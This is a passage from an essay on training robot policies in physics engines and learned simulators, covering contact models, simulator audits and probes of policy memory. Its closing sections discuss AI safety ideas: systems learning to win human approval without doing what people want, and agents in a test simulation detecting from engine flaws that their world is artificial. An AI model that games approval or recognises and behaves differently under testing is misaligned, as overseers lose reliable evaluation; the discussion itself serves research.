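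A companion paper, *Learning Data-Efficient Rigid-Body Contact Models* (2017), replaced the two numbers with a model learned from the drops. The learned model could apply a twisting torque as well as a force, as a small area of contact does. Fazeli and colleagues report that it significantly outperformed the rigid models.

### Two thousand identical pushes

Slow contact also departs from the textbook law. Yu and colleagues at MIT built a robot that automatically pushed objects across a table. According to *Latest Datasets and Technologies Presented in the Workshop on Grasping and Manipulation* (2016), they varied the surface, the object's shape, and the push's position, direction, speed and acceleration. In one part, the robot repeated a 15-centimetre push at 2 centimetres per second 2,000 times on each of four surfaces.

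Under Coulomb's law with one friction coefficient, all 2,000 pushes on a surface should move the object along the same path. The recorded paths spread apart, and on some surfaces they split into separate groups. In *Friction Variability in Planar Pushing Data*, Ma and Rodriguez (2018) found that most of this apparent randomness came from the object's starting orientation. The push was always the same relative to the object, but the object faced a different way each time, and the surface resisted more in some directions than in others. Once they accounted for orientation, the outcome was nearly predictable.

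Randomizing the friction coefficient wouldn't reproduce this. At such a low speed, inertia hardly matters, so doubling the table's friction in every direction doubles the force the robot needs but barely changes the object's path. A friction pyramid wouldn't reproduce it either, because the directions in which its friction is weaker depend on the engine's axes, not the surface.

The recording procedure also influenced the data. After each push, the robot dragged the object back by an off-centre ring. Repeated pushing and dragging turned the object towards particular orientations, near 100 degrees on plywood and 80 degrees on the plastic Delrin. A model trained on this dataset therefore learns from many pushes at these orientations and few at others. Hundreds of pushes also wore down two of the plastic surfaces, which changed their friction during the experiment.

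Coulomb's law leaves out more than direction. *Data-Augmented Contact Model for Rigid Body Simulation* (2018) cites a review by Oden and Martins in which friction can also depend on sliding speed, the history of sliding, vibration, and how long the surfaces have rested against each other. An engineer could write a formula for each effect, but someone would then have to measure its constants for every pair of materials.

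### Adding a learned correction to an engine

Fitting parameters, as PACE does for motors, keeps the engine's laws and changes their numbers. A learned correction can change the form of the result as well. Ota, Jha and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Efficient Learning for Complex and Real-Time Physical Problem Solving using Augmented Simulation*, used one to tilt a circular maze so that a marble rolled to the centre. Their model of the maze was

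next state ≈ MuJoCo's prediction + learned correction

The team first recorded the real marble and fitted four of MuJoCo's friction parameters. They then set the simulator to each recorded state, applied the recorded tilt command and subtracted the simulated result from the real one. They trained a Gaussian process, a statistical method that can work with little data, to predict this difference. A planning program used the corrected model to choose the tilts. They report that the system learned to solve the maze within minutes of real practice.

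The correction can depend only on the variables in the model's state. Ota and colleagues used two tilt angles and the marble's position and speed around its ring, but left out its spin because their camera couldn't measure it. If two marbles differ only in spin, the model applies the same correction to both, although they may roll on differently, and more recordings wouldn't change this.

ASAP, a 2025 method for humanoid robots, corrects for the engine's errors by altering the simulated actions. Engineers train a policy in an engine, run it on the robot and record the motion. A second network then learns to alter each simulated action so that the engine reproduces the recorded motion. The engineers continue training the policy in simulation with this network, then remove the network before running the policy on the robot again.

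This can compensate for weak motors or a wrong delay without anyone having to identify the cause. But altering joint commands can't produce every effect of a wrong force under the foot, because a humanoid's trunk has no motor connecting it to the ground.

*Data-Augmented Contact Model* learns part of the contact rule from data and keeps basic constraints as equations. It drops the assumptions that friction is equal in all directions and that it points against the motion, but people still chose which constraints to keep.

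### Learning the whole simulator

Allen, Rubanova and colleagues (2022), in *Learning rigid dynamics with face interaction graph networks*, gave up the contact law altogether. Their network, FIGNet, represents each object as a mesh of triangles. When triangles on two objects come close, the network computes how they affect each other, passes the result across each mesh, and predicts an acceleration for every corner. The new position follows from

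next position = 2 × current position − previous position + predicted acceleration

with time measured in steps. If the predicted acceleration is zero, the corner keeps moving at constant speed, so the network doesn't have to learn inertia. A final step restores the object's original shape, because separate predictions for the corners would slowly bend it.

Researchers at DeepMind tested FIGNet, a learned simulator, on the pushing data from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They trained it on only 128 real pushes and tuned the friction parameters and time steps of MuJoCo and PyBullet on the same data. On 1,000 test pushes, FIGNet had a lower median error after half a second than either engine.

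Part of that lead may have come from camera errors. In some recordings, the object seems to move before the pusher touches it, and a network can learn to reproduce this error while an engine can't. Allen and colleagues therefore compared FIGNet with a hand-written model of pushing that was given the pusher's exact path. FIGNet was more accurate than this model too, especially in predicting rotation, which suggests it had learned something about friction that the model's formulas lacked.

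The experiment covers slow pushes of 11 objects on four surfaces. A network that predicts these pushes well might still fail when a policy throws or lifts an object. The team also didn't train a policy in FIGNet for the pushing task.

A learned simulator can also inherit an engine's assumptions through its training data. *Few-Shot Neural Differentiable Simulator* (2026) fitted MuJoCo to real contacts, used it to generate a much larger dataset and trained a network on the result. The network was about as accurate as the fitted MuJoCo and more accurate than a fitted version of Brax, another engine. It can be used to calculate how small changes affect a collision, but it learned about contact mostly through MuJoCo's soft contact model.

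### A simulator that hardly ever imagined a fall

A learned simulator used to train a policy must also be right about movements that nobody recorded, because an untrained policy will try them. Singh's November 2026 audit, *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, examined this problem in the Robotic World Model, a published simulator for the four-legged ANYmal D. The simulator's network predicts the next state from the last 32 states and joint commands. Each state is 45 numbers that describe the motion and tilt of the body and the angle, speed and torque of each joint. Each prediction becomes part of the input for the next one, and the policy practises for 100 steps at a time, or two seconds of simulated motion.

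The model's developers had released a trained network and a 10,000-row recording that covers 200 seconds of trotting on flat ground. The recording comes from the simulator Isaac Lab, so a network trained on it learns how the robot behaves in a physics engine. The robot never falls in the recording.

Singh, an independent researcher, rebuilt the network and trained it on eight of the recording's ten episodes. In a pilot study, Singh trained policies in three rebuilt simulators and in the released one, then ran them in a hand-built MuJoCo model of ANYmal D. Singh ran no tests on hardware.

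| Policy | Falls in the MuJoCo test |
|---|---|
| Trained in the rebuilt simulators (three policies) | 80 of 80 episodes for each |
| Trained in the released simulator, pilot study | 10% |
| Trained in the released simulator, main study (two policies) | 37% |
| The developers' own finished policy | 1 of 80 episodes |

During training, the failed policies earned higher imagined rewards (3.79 to 5.13) than the policy from the released simulator (2.07). They had moved into states 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as those the developers' policy visits. In those states, the simulators' errors favoured the policies, and at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes ended in a fall.

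The missing falls can't be the whole explanation. When Singh gave the released simulator the true motion leading up to eight falls of its own policy, it predicted none of them, yet that policy walked much better. The released simulator also had the advantages of far more training data, reportedly six million steps, and five output networks. Policy training subtracts the networks' disagreement from the reward, which discourages the policy from entering states that the simulator's training data covers poorly. The three rebuilt simulators each had one output network and no such penalty.

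The MuJoCo test also depends on Singh's choices. Singh replaced ANYmal's learned actuator network, which wasn't available, with a PD controller and a fixed delay, and chose the friction, contact softness, armature and joint damping from a grid of 108 combinations. The developers' policy still worked with these changes, so it was possible to pass the test. But the test can't show how the other policies would do on the real robot, and it doesn't contradict the developers' report that their method has worked on hardware.

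### Accurate predictions, poor policies

Singh also tested how errors grow when a simulator runs on its own predictions. Some of the rebuilt networks learned to predict one step from recorded states. Others learned to predict eight steps from their own output. The one-step networks were slightly more accurate at one step, but their small errors grew at a rate of 0.61 per second, while those of the eight-step networks shrank at 0.43 per second. Over two seconds, a small error is therefore multiplied by

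e^(0.61 × 2) ≈ 3.4 or e^(−0.43 × 2) ≈ 0.42

Testing the networks on single predictions would favour the wrong one. But errors that shrink don't guarantee a good simulator. The policies that always fell came from networks trained on eight steps, and the released simulator amplifies small errors, yet its policies could walk.

If the recording was too narrow, more varied data should help. Singh generated six million steps in the MuJoCo model, some of them with failed policies and random motion, and trained new simulators from scratch. One of these predicted the MuJoCo robot more accurately than the released simulator did at 1, 8 and 100 steps. But when Singh ran the developers' policy in this new simulator, the imagined robot fell in 39% of episodes, while in the released simulator it never fell.

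A policy trained in a related version of this simulator learned to end each episode at once, because the penalty for disagreement outweighed the reward for walking. Its imagined episodes shrank from 228 steps to one. Singh traced part of the failure to incorrect scaling of the state and to training that covered only about a tenth of the data. The experiment shows that a small average error along recorded motions isn't enough to make a good simulator, but it doesn't rule out that broad data could produce one.

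Running a trusted policy inside the simulator was a better check than measuring the error at eight steps. Among 19 related simulators, it more accurately predicted which ones would produce walking policies. Someone building a first simulator can't use this check, because they have no trusted policy yet. The check may also measure only how much a simulator differs from the one in which the trusted policy works.

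### Predicting what the camera will see

Video-based world models extend learned simulation from joint angles to camera images. Given an image and an action, they generate the images that should follow. In December 2025, Google DeepMind described using its video generator Veo to compare policies for a two-armed robot. This approach requires no object meshes or contact law, so it can cover cloth, food and cluttered kitchens that would take engineers a long time to model.

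Unlike physics engines, video models don't represent contact forces explicitly. A hand that presses a cup with 5 newtons may look the same as one that presses with 20, until the cup slips or cracks. If the training recordings don't show what happens next, a video model can generate a convincing picture of a grasp that would fail.

### Learning on the real robot

Training on hardware removes the simulated contact law from the training loop, and two projects in 2022 showed that it could be fast. In *A Walk in the Park*, a four-legged robot learned to walk in about 20 minutes, and in *DayDreamer* another learned in about an hour, starting on its back. *DayDreamer* combined real practice with a learned simulator and kept updating the simulator with the robot's new experience. If the policy moved into states where the simulator was wrong, the robot soon collected data there to correct it, whereas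 the ANYmal recording couldn't supply such corrections.

Training in an engine can still help a robot learn what to try. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that exploring requires less precision than succeeding. A policy needs the right friction to push a puck to a target, but it can find out how far the puck slides just by hitting it in various ways, which it can learn to do with the wrong friction. The team trained a set of exploratory policies in simulation, ran them on a real arm and used the resulting data to learn the task. This worked in all six trials, while standard transfer of a policy trained to solve the task worked in none. With only six trials each, the exact success rates are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

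Wagenmaker and colleagues also derive conditions under which this approach needs far fewer real attempts than direct transfer. One is a limit on how much the simulator's steps can differ from reality. An engine with the wrong friction can still be useful, but a robot would learn nothing about hitting a puck that never moves in simulation.

Training on a physical robot suits a small machine that can fall safely more than it suits a 100-kilogram humanoid. It also ties the policy to the floor, objects and robot used in training.

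### What data can correct and what people still decide

The best argument for learning from measurements is that it can correct errors no engineer thought of. FIGNet didn't require a formula for how a pushed object twists, and ASAP doesn't require anyone to identify whether a humanoid's ankle is weak or slow. A network can learn from the pushes that plywood resists more in one direction, even if nobody suspected it. Parameter fitting, by contrast, is limited to effects the engine already includes.

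But a network can learn an effect only if its inputs and training procedure allow it to. FIGNet's training procedure rotates each scene by a random angle about the vertical axis to produce more training examples. On the pushing data, this would teach the network that a table resists sliding equally in every direction, which Ma and Rodriguez found to be wrong for these surfaces.

| Example | Motions recorded | What counts as the state | Built-in structure |
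|---|---|---|---|
| Engines fitted to tosses | One cube on one table | Position, orientation and velocity | Each engine's contact law |
| Corrected marble maze | Runs by the planning program | Tilt, and the marble's position and speed, without spin | MuJoCo plus a correction |
| FIGNet | Slow pushes of 11 objects | Meshes and their recent positions | Rigid shapes, and forces only between nearby triangles |
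| Robotic World Model | Trotting at about twenty speeds and turning rates | 45 numbers for body and joints, without terrain | A network with memory, trained on eight-step predictions |
| Learning on the robot | Whatever the policy tries in the places people put it | The robot's sensor readings | The reward, the policy network and the safety limits |

Some of these decisions are hard to notice. The Robotic World Model's network predicts each value y with a mean m and a standard deviation s, which should express its uncertainty. Training draws a random value from this prediction and penalizes its squared distance from y. On average, the penalty is

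(m − y)² + s²

This is smallest when s is zero, however noisy the robot is, so the formula pushes the network's predicted uncertainty towards zero. Singh found that the network's typical error one step ahead was 1,827 times its predicted uncertainty. The policy's training doesn't use the predicted uncertainty, but its small size is a consequence of the formula and not a measure of how predictable ANYmal is.

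Developers also have to decide when to stop training. For the Robotic World Model, the configuration file gives 500 iterations, the paper 2,500 and the label on the released network 5,000. Singh continued training copies of the released network on walking data from the MuJoCo model. At the original learning rate, most copies still produced a walking policy after 5 further updates, but none did after 20. All 18 copies that Singh tested predicted one and eight steps ahead more accurately than the original, so a developer who used those prediction errors to decide when to stop would have continued training.

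## Is the learned skill knowledge of physics or a copy of the engineers' assumptions?

People decide much of what goes into a simulator, whether it is hand-written or learned, and the policy learns from the result. To help separate their influence from that of physics, we can call a feature of the policy's behaviour an imprint of a modeling choice to the extent that the feature would change if the choice were different and the real world stayed the same.

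### Testing a grip for imprints

In the earlier grip example, the smallest constant grip force that always holds the object is its weight divided by twice the lowest friction coefficient in the training range. The weight comes from gravity and the object's mass, and the factor of two comes from the number of fingers. Changing any of these would mean simulating a different planet, object or hand. The engineer chooses the lowest friction coefficient, however, and lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 raised the force from 10 to 25 newtons. The real object stayed the same, so the extra 15 newtons came from the choice of range.

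A policy can also learn behavior that comes from the solver. In MuJoCo's soft contact model, an object held between two motionless fingertips creeps downwards. With a round friction cone, one contact point per finger, a time constant of 0.02 seconds and an impedance of 0.9, the model's formulas give a creep of about 5 millimetres per second, and squeezing harder doesn't reduce it. A policy trained in this simulation might learn to nudge the object back up every few seconds. Raising the impratio setting from 1 to 10 would cut the creep to half a millimetre per second. If policies trained with the higher setting no longer nudged the object, that would show that the nudging came from the solver.

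To run this test, researchers would have to train several policies with each setting, because random seeds also change behaviour. Few published experiments come close to this design. Kovalev and colleagues changed only the motor values for their walking robot, but they trained just one policy with each set of values.

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) reports a similar comparison by OpenAI, using a robot hand that turned a block. OpenAI trained two policies for about 14 days each, with the same settings except for the randomization. One used randomization ranges that engineers had set by hand, and the other used OpenAI's method of widening the ranges during training. In simulation they did about equally well, averaging 42.5 and 40.5 successful turns out of a possible 50. On the real hand, they averaged 2.7 and 13.3 over ten trials each. The choice of ranges thus made a large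 difference to the skill, though the simulated scores didn't reveal it and a count of successes can't show which movements changed.

### What transfer to hardware proves

The main reason to think these policies have learned some physics is that they work on machines they never trained on. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained one small network, with 2,084 adjustable numbers, to fly quadrotors (drones with four propellers). They first drew 1,000 simulated quadrotors from a broad distribution and trained a separate policy for each, then trained the small network to imitate all 1,000 policies.

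One policy trained in simulation flew ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms without further training. It also handled conditions missing from the simulation, such as a flexible frame and a mixture of two- and three-bladed propellers on the same drone. A policy that had learned only the quirks of one simulator would be very unlikely to do this.

But such success doesn't rule out harmless quirks, since a hand that grips with 25 newtons when 10 would be enough still holds the object. The quadrotors also flew without contact, apart from a few deliberate pokes, so they hardly tested a contact law, which policies for walking or grasping depend on constantly.

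### Reading a policy's memory

A policy with memory can adapt to the particular object or robot it is controlling. OpenAI used probes to look for evidence of this in the network that manipulated the Rubik's cube. A probe is a small separate model trained to predict a quantity from a network's internal activity. If its predictions are accurate on new cases, the activity contains information about that quantity.

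OpenAI used probes to predict, from the policy's memory, whether a simulated cube's size, its mass, the strength of gravity and the length of the time step were each above or below average. At the start of an episode, the probes' accuracy was close to chance. As the hand manipulated the cube, accuracy rose above 80% for size but reached only 50 to 60% for mass. The researchers suggest that size matters more than mass for turning the faces of a Rubik's cube. In line with this, a policy that flipped a plain block by tossing it stored more information about mass.

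A finer probe divided the range of cube sizes, which was 17 to 18 millimetres wide, into eight equal intervals. Within five seconds, the uncertainty fell from 3 bits (eight equally likely intervals) to about 2 bits (four). The memory had therefore narrowed the size to a range of roughly 9 millimetres.

The policy also used what it stored in memory. Over 10,000 simulated trials, a typical flip of the cube eventually took about 4 seconds, 1.6 seconds less than the first flip. When the researchers erased the memory partway through, the flips slowed down and then sped up again. When they changed the simulated physics but left the memory intact, the policy failed more often than after an erasure. They attribute the additional failures to actions that suited the old physics.

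These experiments show that the policy inferred hidden properties of its simulated surroundings, but the probes could test only for quantities that the engineers had represented and varied. Gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared in simulation, although the real hand operated only under Earth's gravity. The policy also stored more information as the randomization ranges widened. In the block task, a probe for size was right 68% of the time with the narrowest ranges and 83% with the widest. The narrower ranges came from earlier stages of training, so longer training may explain part of the increase. If the ranges explain the rest, even the policy's ability to measure an object depends partly on the ranges the engineers chose.

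In a newer, more precise test, Eschmann and colleagues used a linear probe, a weighted sum of values in the network's memory, to predict a quadrotor's thrust-to-weight ratio. The probe explained about 95% of the variation between simulated quadrotors, with a typical error of about 0.2. They had never trained the network to report this ratio, so the ratio must have been useful for flying.

In *SleepWalking*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) probed a policy that walks over rough terrain without cameras. They found information about the robot's state and the terrain in every layer before the output layer. This is weaker evidence that a policy learns such information on its own, because they had trained the network to reconstruct those same quantities. They point out that one can't tell from successful behaviour alone whether a policy has retained such information or only exploited correlations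 in its training.

The quantities a policy infers may also differ from those in a physics textbook. A 1.5-kilogram drone with a maximum thrust of 30 newtons and a 1-kilogram drone with a maximum of 20 newtons both hover at 49% of full thrust. A policy that commands thrust as a fraction of the maximum doesn't need to distinguish between them. In *Interpreting Control Latents for System Identification via Conditional Flow Matching*, Zhang, Zhang and Mueller (2026) hypothesize that policies with memory therefore learn to recognize families of machines that behave alike, rather than individual masses or motor strengths.

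To test this, they trained one network to turn a flight policy's internal code into many possible drones and another to turn it into a single best guess. They then calculated the motor commands a standard controller would give for each decoded drone and compared them with the policy's own commands during real flights. On a fast figure-eight, the commands calculated for the first network's drones had a correlation of 0.72 with the policy's, compared with 0.08 for the second network's.

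The result supports the idea of families, since a single guess can land between several plausible drones and match none of them. But training had also encouraged the internal code to preserve physical parameters, so the experiment doesn't show that a policy would organize its memory this way without that encouragement.

### The case for an imprint

Even a perfect learning algorithm would produce the best policy for the physics engine and parameter ranges that engineers chose, not for the real world. A fact about real floors can influence the policy only if the simulation reflects it in some form.

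The drone experiments show how a skill that is otherwise good physics can still reflect the engineers' assumptions. In Eschmann and colleagues' simulator, the policy always received the drone's exact current velocity. A drone that accelerates strongly after a given motor command has a high thrust-to-weight ratio, so changes in velocity are an excellent way to identify the drone. On some real drones, the velocity came from external cameras and arrived late, and these drones bobbed slowly up and down.

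The team reproduced the bobbing in simulation by delaying the velocity readings by 10 to 30 milliseconds. They conclude that the policy relies too heavily on velocity and suggest training with more noise in those readings. If policies trained with that noise relied on other sensors instead, the current reliance would meet the definition of an imprint. The inference from acceleration to thrust is sound mechanics, but the policy's reliance on one sensor reflects the engineers' decision to make that sensor perfect in simulation.

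Repeated tuning before a published success also weakens the argument from transfer. OpenAI's researchers wrote that their earlier results with the block followed "multiple months of iterative manual tuning". Bjelonic and colleagues describe a common, ad hoc practice of repeatedly adjusting the reward after seeing a real robot misbehave. If each revision independently had a 10% chance of working on the robot by luck, the chance of at least one success in 20 revisions would be about 88%. A reader who saw only the final success would overestimate how well the simulation represented reality.

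### What engineers bring back from the robot

This calculation treats each revision as a blind guess, but engineers learn from failures. A result of "fell" or "didn't fall" carries at most one bit of information. An engineer who sees the robot's ankle stick learns much more, and may add joint friction to the simulation, as *HuMBLE* did for the Atlas humanoid. The engineer thereby puts a fact about the real ankle into the policy's training, even though the policy never practised on that ankle.

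A modeling choice can therefore shape a learned skill and still carry knowledge of the world. Wider friction ranges change how Atlas walks, but the engineers would probably have chosen different ranges if the real ankle had moved freely. How much a feature of the skill owes to reality depends on both whether the feature depends on the modeling choice and whether that choice depended on the real robot. A default that nobody checked did not depend on the robot. The joint values that Bjelonic and colleagues fitted to recordings did, and so did a range that engineers revised after a fall, though much less precisely.

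Facts can be distorted as engineers pass them on to the robot. *Robust Humanoid Walking on Compliant and Uneven Terrain with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that MuJoCo has only a simple law for joint friction, while real joint friction is more complicated. The researchers had the program draw new values for friction, damping and mass about every half second, less time than a leg takes to swing forward, instead of modeling the more complicated law. The joint's dry friction could be from 2 to 8 newton-metres.

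Real joints don't change their friction at random twice a second, and the masses of a robot's legs don't change at all, but the model does reflect the fact that no single friction value describes a joint. The researchers found that redrawing the values during an episode was much more effective than drawing them once per episode.

Facts that enter through tuning may also apply only narrowly. When OpenAI retested its 2018 block-turning policy on the real hand in 2019, the average number of successes had fallen from 18.8 to 4.0. The researchers suspect that changes to the hand and other equipment were responsible. The new test had only ten trials, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the drop suggests that months of tuning had fitted the policy to one hand in one condition.

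### When agreement between engines counts

If no single engine is right, one might trust the behaviour that appears in several. The population biologist Richard Levins defended this strategy for models of nature in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). He argued that no manageable model can be fully general, realistic and precise at once, and recommended studying the same problem with several models that simplify it differently. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", and called a result that follows from all the models a robust theorem.

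His example of a robust theorem is that species in uncertain environments evolve to live in a wider range of conditions. He derived it from three models. Two solve for the best possible population and leave out genetics, while the third includes a simple genetic mechanism.

He also described a case in which agreement was misleading. Two models both implied that species able to multiply faster have smaller average populations. One was the logistic equation, in which a population x grows at the rate

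r × x × (K − x) / K

where r is the rate of increase and K is the number the environment can support. The other was a model of many predators and prey. Levins traced both results to an unintended property of r, which also made populations crash faster when they were too large. The result could even reverse if something else killed a fixed share p of the population. The population then settles at

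K × (1 − p/r)

With K = 1,000 and p = 0.1, the population is 500 for r = 0.2 and 800 for r = 0.5, so the species that multiplies faster has the larger population.

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that agreement among false models doesn't establish a truth. If at least one model in a set is true, anything they all imply must be true, but scientists seldom know that one is. If none is, the models may agree because of something they have in common and not because of a feature of the world. Orzack and Sober also questioned what it means for models to be independent.

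The objection applies fully to physics engines, since none of them is exactly true. It means that robustness analysis cannot guarantee truth, but Levins may not have intended it to. *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality* interprets him as describing a way to keep improving models, with truth always provisional. *Strategies of model building in population genetics* argues, in response to Orzack and Sober, that robustness analysis is a tool for something close to confirmation.

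Agreement between physics engines is stronger evidence that a trick will work on hardware if the engines' errors are independent. Suppose a trick that fails on hardware has a 20% chance of working in each of three engines. If the errors are independent, the trick will work in all three only 0.8% of the time, so agreement is strong evidence that it is sound. If all three engines use the same contact code and the error is in that code, the trick will work in all three 20% of the time, and the second and third engines add no evidence.

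Several popular engines share their contact modeling. Genesis World uses MuJoCo's contact method, including its solref and solimp parameters, and Newton can run MuJoCo's own solver. SAPIEN uses PhysX, as Isaac Lab does by default. A researcher who trains a policy in MuJoCo and confirms it in Genesis World and Newton may therefore have tested it on only one contact model.

The creeping object is an example from robotics of Levins's misleading case. Genesis World's soft contact, like MuJoCo's, lets objects drift sideways, and the remedy in both engines is an extra pass that is off by default. If a policy learned to nudge the object back up in both engines, the results would agree because both engines use soft contact.

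Engines that share a contact law can still produce different results for other reasons, as when policies trained in Genesis mostly failed in MuJoCo in Lei and colleagues' tests. Newton's conversion to MuJoCo, for example, drops joint speed limits because MuJoCo has no equivalent setting. In very complicated scenes, the conversion can also cause some parts that should pass through each other to collide, without warning. A failure after such a conversion may therefore have causes unrelated to contact.

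A better set of engines, such as PhysX, MuJoCo and Kamino, would relax different laws. Behaviour that appears in all three is unlikely to depend on the corners of a friction pyramid or on soft contact. But these engines still share the usual assumptions that rigid bodies touch at points and that the friction coefficient doesn't depend on the direction of sliding. The 2,000 pushes across plywood showed that the last assumption can be wrong, and agreement among the three engines wouldn't reveal the error.

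### Falsehoods that work

A simulation can also be useful because of something false in it. In *Models of Success versus the Success of Models* (2006), the philosopher Eric Winsberg discusses artificial viscosity. A shock wave in a gas is much thinner than the cells of a typical simulation grid, so the computation breaks down there. Physicists therefore make the simulated gas far more viscous at the shock than any real gas, which spreads the shock over several cells and lets the simulation get the surrounding flow right. Winsberg argues that scientists can rely on such a technique because of its record of success, without believing that it describes the gas.

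MuJoCo's softness has a similar role. No real floor becomes stiffer under a heavier box, but modeling the floor this way gives the solver a unique answer and lets thousands of simulations run without failing. The armature that Cyberdog 2 needed in MuJoCo may be another unrealistic assumption of this kind, if it mainly kept the computation stable.

Past success with a simulation method is evidence only for the kinds of use in which it succeeded. Nobody would use artificial viscosity to study the inside of a shock wave, and the creep in simulated contacts that hardly affects a walking robot matters to a hand that must hold a cup for a minute. Reinforcement learning makes this limit harder to respect, because a policy earns reward from the false parts of a simulation as readily as from the true ones, while a physicist knows which parts to ignore.

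### What the engine passes on about people

These policies mostly learn mechanics and engineering habits from people. The mechanics includes Newton's laws, Coulomb friction and the inertia that a motor's rotor adds through its gears. The habits include approximating friction cones with four-sided pyramids, choosing round numbers for default settings and allowing a 20% margin on either side of a measured value. None of this has much to do with what people want, believe or feel.

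The reward contains a little more. Pan and colleagues' walking reward has 19 terms, including penalties for stumbling, sliding the feet and placing them the wrong distance apart. Bjelonic and colleagues use four terms, which reward the commanded speed and penalize energy losses, collisions and hard footfalls. Both lists reflect what the researchers consider good walking, but not why they want a robot to walk. Simulated stairs and mugs are also shaped by human bodies, since people build steps to suit their legs and handles to suit their fingers. Policies that imitate recorded human movements, such as those in Lei and colleagues' experiments, learn directly from people, but mainly how they move.

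This matters to some proposals for making advanced AI safer. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019) urge researchers to put more effort into systems that don't model human behaviour or preferences. One reason they give is that if developers train a system to predict what people approve of, people's approval becomes a weaker test of that system, which may have learned to win approval without doing what people want. A system trained only on physical tasks would have less opportunity to learn this, although Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that even technical problems carry some information about the people who pose them.

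Jake Cannell (2022), in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, proposes that developers raise AI agents in a closed simulation and observe how they treat one another. The agents would know nothing about modern computers, so they shouldn't realize they are being tested. They would have far richer lives than a robot that practises walking, and they would learn about minds from each other. The robot experiments therefore support only a modest part of such plans. They show that training in a physics engine can produce useful physical skills with little human data, but not that it can produce general intelligence or good values.

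An engine's flaws contain clues about its makers, but whether an agent could learn from them is conjecture. Many engines store positions as 32-bit binary floating-point numbers, whose spacing grows with distance from the origin. Neighbouring positions are about 0.1 micrometres apart at 1 metre and about 0.06 millimetres apart at 1 kilometre. An agent that measured this could infer that its world has a centre and that its resolution changes in factors of two. If the engine used a friction pyramid, the agent could also find that friction depends on direction. If contacts recovered with a time constant of 20 milliseconds and the simulation advanced in 2-millisecond steps, the ratio of exactly ten might hint that the makers count in tens.

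Such clues would reveal more about the makers' computers than about what the makers wanted. Stairs, handles and rewards would be better evidence of what they wanted, and would remain after developers had fixed every error in the engine. But a clue that the world is artificial could alone spoil the test Cannell proposes.

There is little reason to expect today's robot policies to reason this way. The drone policy has only 2,084 adjustable numbers, and it is rewarded for flying well, not for explaining the world. A policy can also exploit a flaw without being able to explain it. OpenAI's seekers rode on boxes because it helped them win, and nothing in that result suggests that they had any internal representation of the programmers who had made it possible.

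Researchers could study a simpler version of the question with existing methods. They could train a policy with memory in several engines at once, as Lei and colleagues trained theirs, and then test whether a probe can identify the current engine from the policy's memory. If it can, they could run the policy on a real robot and test whether a probe can also distinguish hardware from simulation.
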